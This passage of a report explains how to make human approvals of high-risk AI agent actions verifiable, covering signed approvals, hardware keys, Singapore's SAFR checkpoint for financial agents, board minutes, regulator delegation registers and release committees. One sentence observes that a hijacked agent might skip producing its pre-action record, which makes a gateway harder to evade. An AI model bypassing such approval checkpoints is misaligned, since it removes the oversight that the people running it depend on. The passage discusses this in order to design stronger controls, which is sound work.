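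Both services record the approvers' responses. Their documentation describes people logging in and voting, but doesn't mention a signature from each person's own key. An auditor then relies on the provider's record that someone approved, which is similar to how Schrock treats a service that signs for its users. That may be good enough for changes to a company's own database, but for a release that a regulator might investigate years later, the committee should also keep signatures that don't depend on the provider.

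### Hardware keys for one approver

IBM, the login company Auth0 and the security-key maker Yubico offer a design for approving high-risk AI actions with a physical key. When an AI agent proposes such an action, the system sends a person a request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" through a separate channel. The person reviews the request and taps the key to approve it.

IBM describes the result as clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. A tap alone shows only that somebody was present, so a customer should also require a PIN or fingerprint. The announcement describes only one approver, so a committee would have to set the number of approvals required and check that the keys belong to different people.

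### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

Singapore has gone further than most countries in describing where in the process an approval should happen when an AI agent handles money. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS wrote the paper with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain.

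SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four parts. One matches the agent to an entry in a register, a second stores the rules that apply, a third compares the proposed action with those rules, and a fourth keeps a log that makes tampering detectable. Each action then runs automatically, runs with a flag for later review, waits for a person's approval, or is refused.

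A bank's AI agent might make a routine payment within its limits at once, while a large payment to a new supplier might wait for a person. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the factors that SAFR uses to tell such cases apart: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive regulators are to it, and how unusual it is. Boksic's employer sells software for monitoring the traffic that SAFR would check, so the article has a commercial purpose, but it quotes the white paper at length.

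One of those quotations is about agents handing over to people, which at present often means just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. SAFR's log should capture what the agent submitted, the limits and rules that applied, the outcome, the basis for it, and the time each stage took. Boksic's version of the list has no separate entry for the person who approved. A bank could record the approver under the basis for the outcome, but the approver should have a separate entry that includes their signature.

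The four parts of SAFR focus far more on identifying the agent than on identifying the reviewer, and none specifies how many reviewers are required. A bank could address both gaps at the third outcome, when an action waits for a person. The checkpoint could require three valid approvals and repeat the executor's checks before releasing the payment.

Fintech News Singapore describes two places where the bank could put the checkpoint. The agent can produce a record for checking before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. A hijacked agent might skip producing the record, but the gateway is harder to avoid if the agent has no other route to the payment system.

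SAFR is still developing. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released open-source software that shows how to build it. On 19 November MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a "know your agent" protocol, which The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* describes as a way to tell a bank whom an agent represents and what authority it has. When a company's agent requests a payment, the bank would also need to know whether the company's own rules require two directors to approve it.

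Guidance for other sectors is more general. IMDA, Singapore's digital technology and media authority, advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible agent actions and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. These audits are easy to neglect once an approval checkpoint is running.

### What a board can adopt

Directors meet a few times a year and often have no technical background, so a board is unlikely to want a signing protocol for every decision. Boards already keep minutes, and small changes would make those minutes much better evidence of each director's approval.

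The company secretary usually writes the minutes, and the directors approve them at a later meeting. Until then, people who carry out a decision often rely on the secretary's word without seeing each director's vote. For a high-risk release, each director could confirm her own vote in writing on the day of the vote, using a contact address that the company recorded in advance. The resolution should include the model's version number and hash, and attach the safety report that the directors read. Before opening access, the person carrying out the release could call two of the directors on known numbers.

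When a director recuses herself, the minutes should record that she did not vote, whether she left before the discussion or only before the vote, and whether she had already given the others her opinion. The board should decide beforehand whether a recused director counts toward attendance and whether the number of approvals needed stays the same without her. If a five-member committee needs three approvals and two members recuse themselves, the remaining three must all agree. Lowering the requirement to two would make the action easier to approve just when two members have a conflict of interest.

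A board could also reserve written consent for routine matters. Written consent is quick, but directors who sign separately don't hear each other's doubts, so a meeting is worth the extra time for a release that nobody can undo.

### What a regulator can adopt

The head of a regulator usually delegates powers to officials, so the regulator's approver list is a register of delegations. Its weak point is that it can go out of date when officials change jobs, go on leave or have deputies cover for them. Each entry should give the official's name and post, the kinds of decision they may approve, any limits, and the dates their authority starts and ends. A deputy who covers for two weeks should have an entry that expires after two weeks.

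In the EU, officials could sign with qualified electronic signatures, which would spare the regulator from building its own enrolment system. The regulator would still have to check the register at the moment of action, because the certificate doesn't show what an official may decide. Where two officials must agree, each should write down her reasons before seeing the other's. The regulator should keep both sets, because a company or a court may later ask why it approved something.

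A company that receives an order from a regulator needs to know that the order is genuine, but has no reason to track the regulator's staff. The regulator could issue its final decision under a single official seal or threshold signature and keep the officials' separate approvals on file. It would have to publish the public key in advance.

A regulator can also ask AI developers for better evidence without waiting for a new technical standard. If it has the power to request records, it could choose a few past releases and ask for the original approvals, the list of approvers in force at the time, the exact text they approved and any refusals. If a company can produce only an email from the project manager saying "all approved", the regulator can specify which records are missing.

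### What an internal committee can adopt

An internal release committee is best placed to use device keys because it is small, its members work for or near the company, and the company controls the system that opens access. Each member could enrol two security keys in person, one for daily use and a spare kept in a safe. The executor must count approvals from either key as the same person's. With a spare, a lost phone or key delays a release by an hour instead of days.

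The committee could start by having members sign the hash of each request and having someone outside the product team check the signatures by hand. This is slow but manageable for two releases a month, and the committee would soon find practical problems, such as a proposer who keeps editing the request after members have signed. The company could then move the checks into the deployment system.

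If the committee prefers a commercial service, it should choose the settings as carefully as the supplier. It should turn off self-approval, make the time limits as short as possible while leaving members enough time to read, and require approval for changes to the approvers' accounts. It should also check whether the way the service handles a single refusal suits the action. Letting one person block a request to shut down a dangerous agent, for example, would be a mistake.

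The company's IT staff can usually reset an employee's login. If they also manage the device of a member from outside the company, she is less independent than she appears. She should keep her own key and have a contact route that doesn't pass through the company's email.
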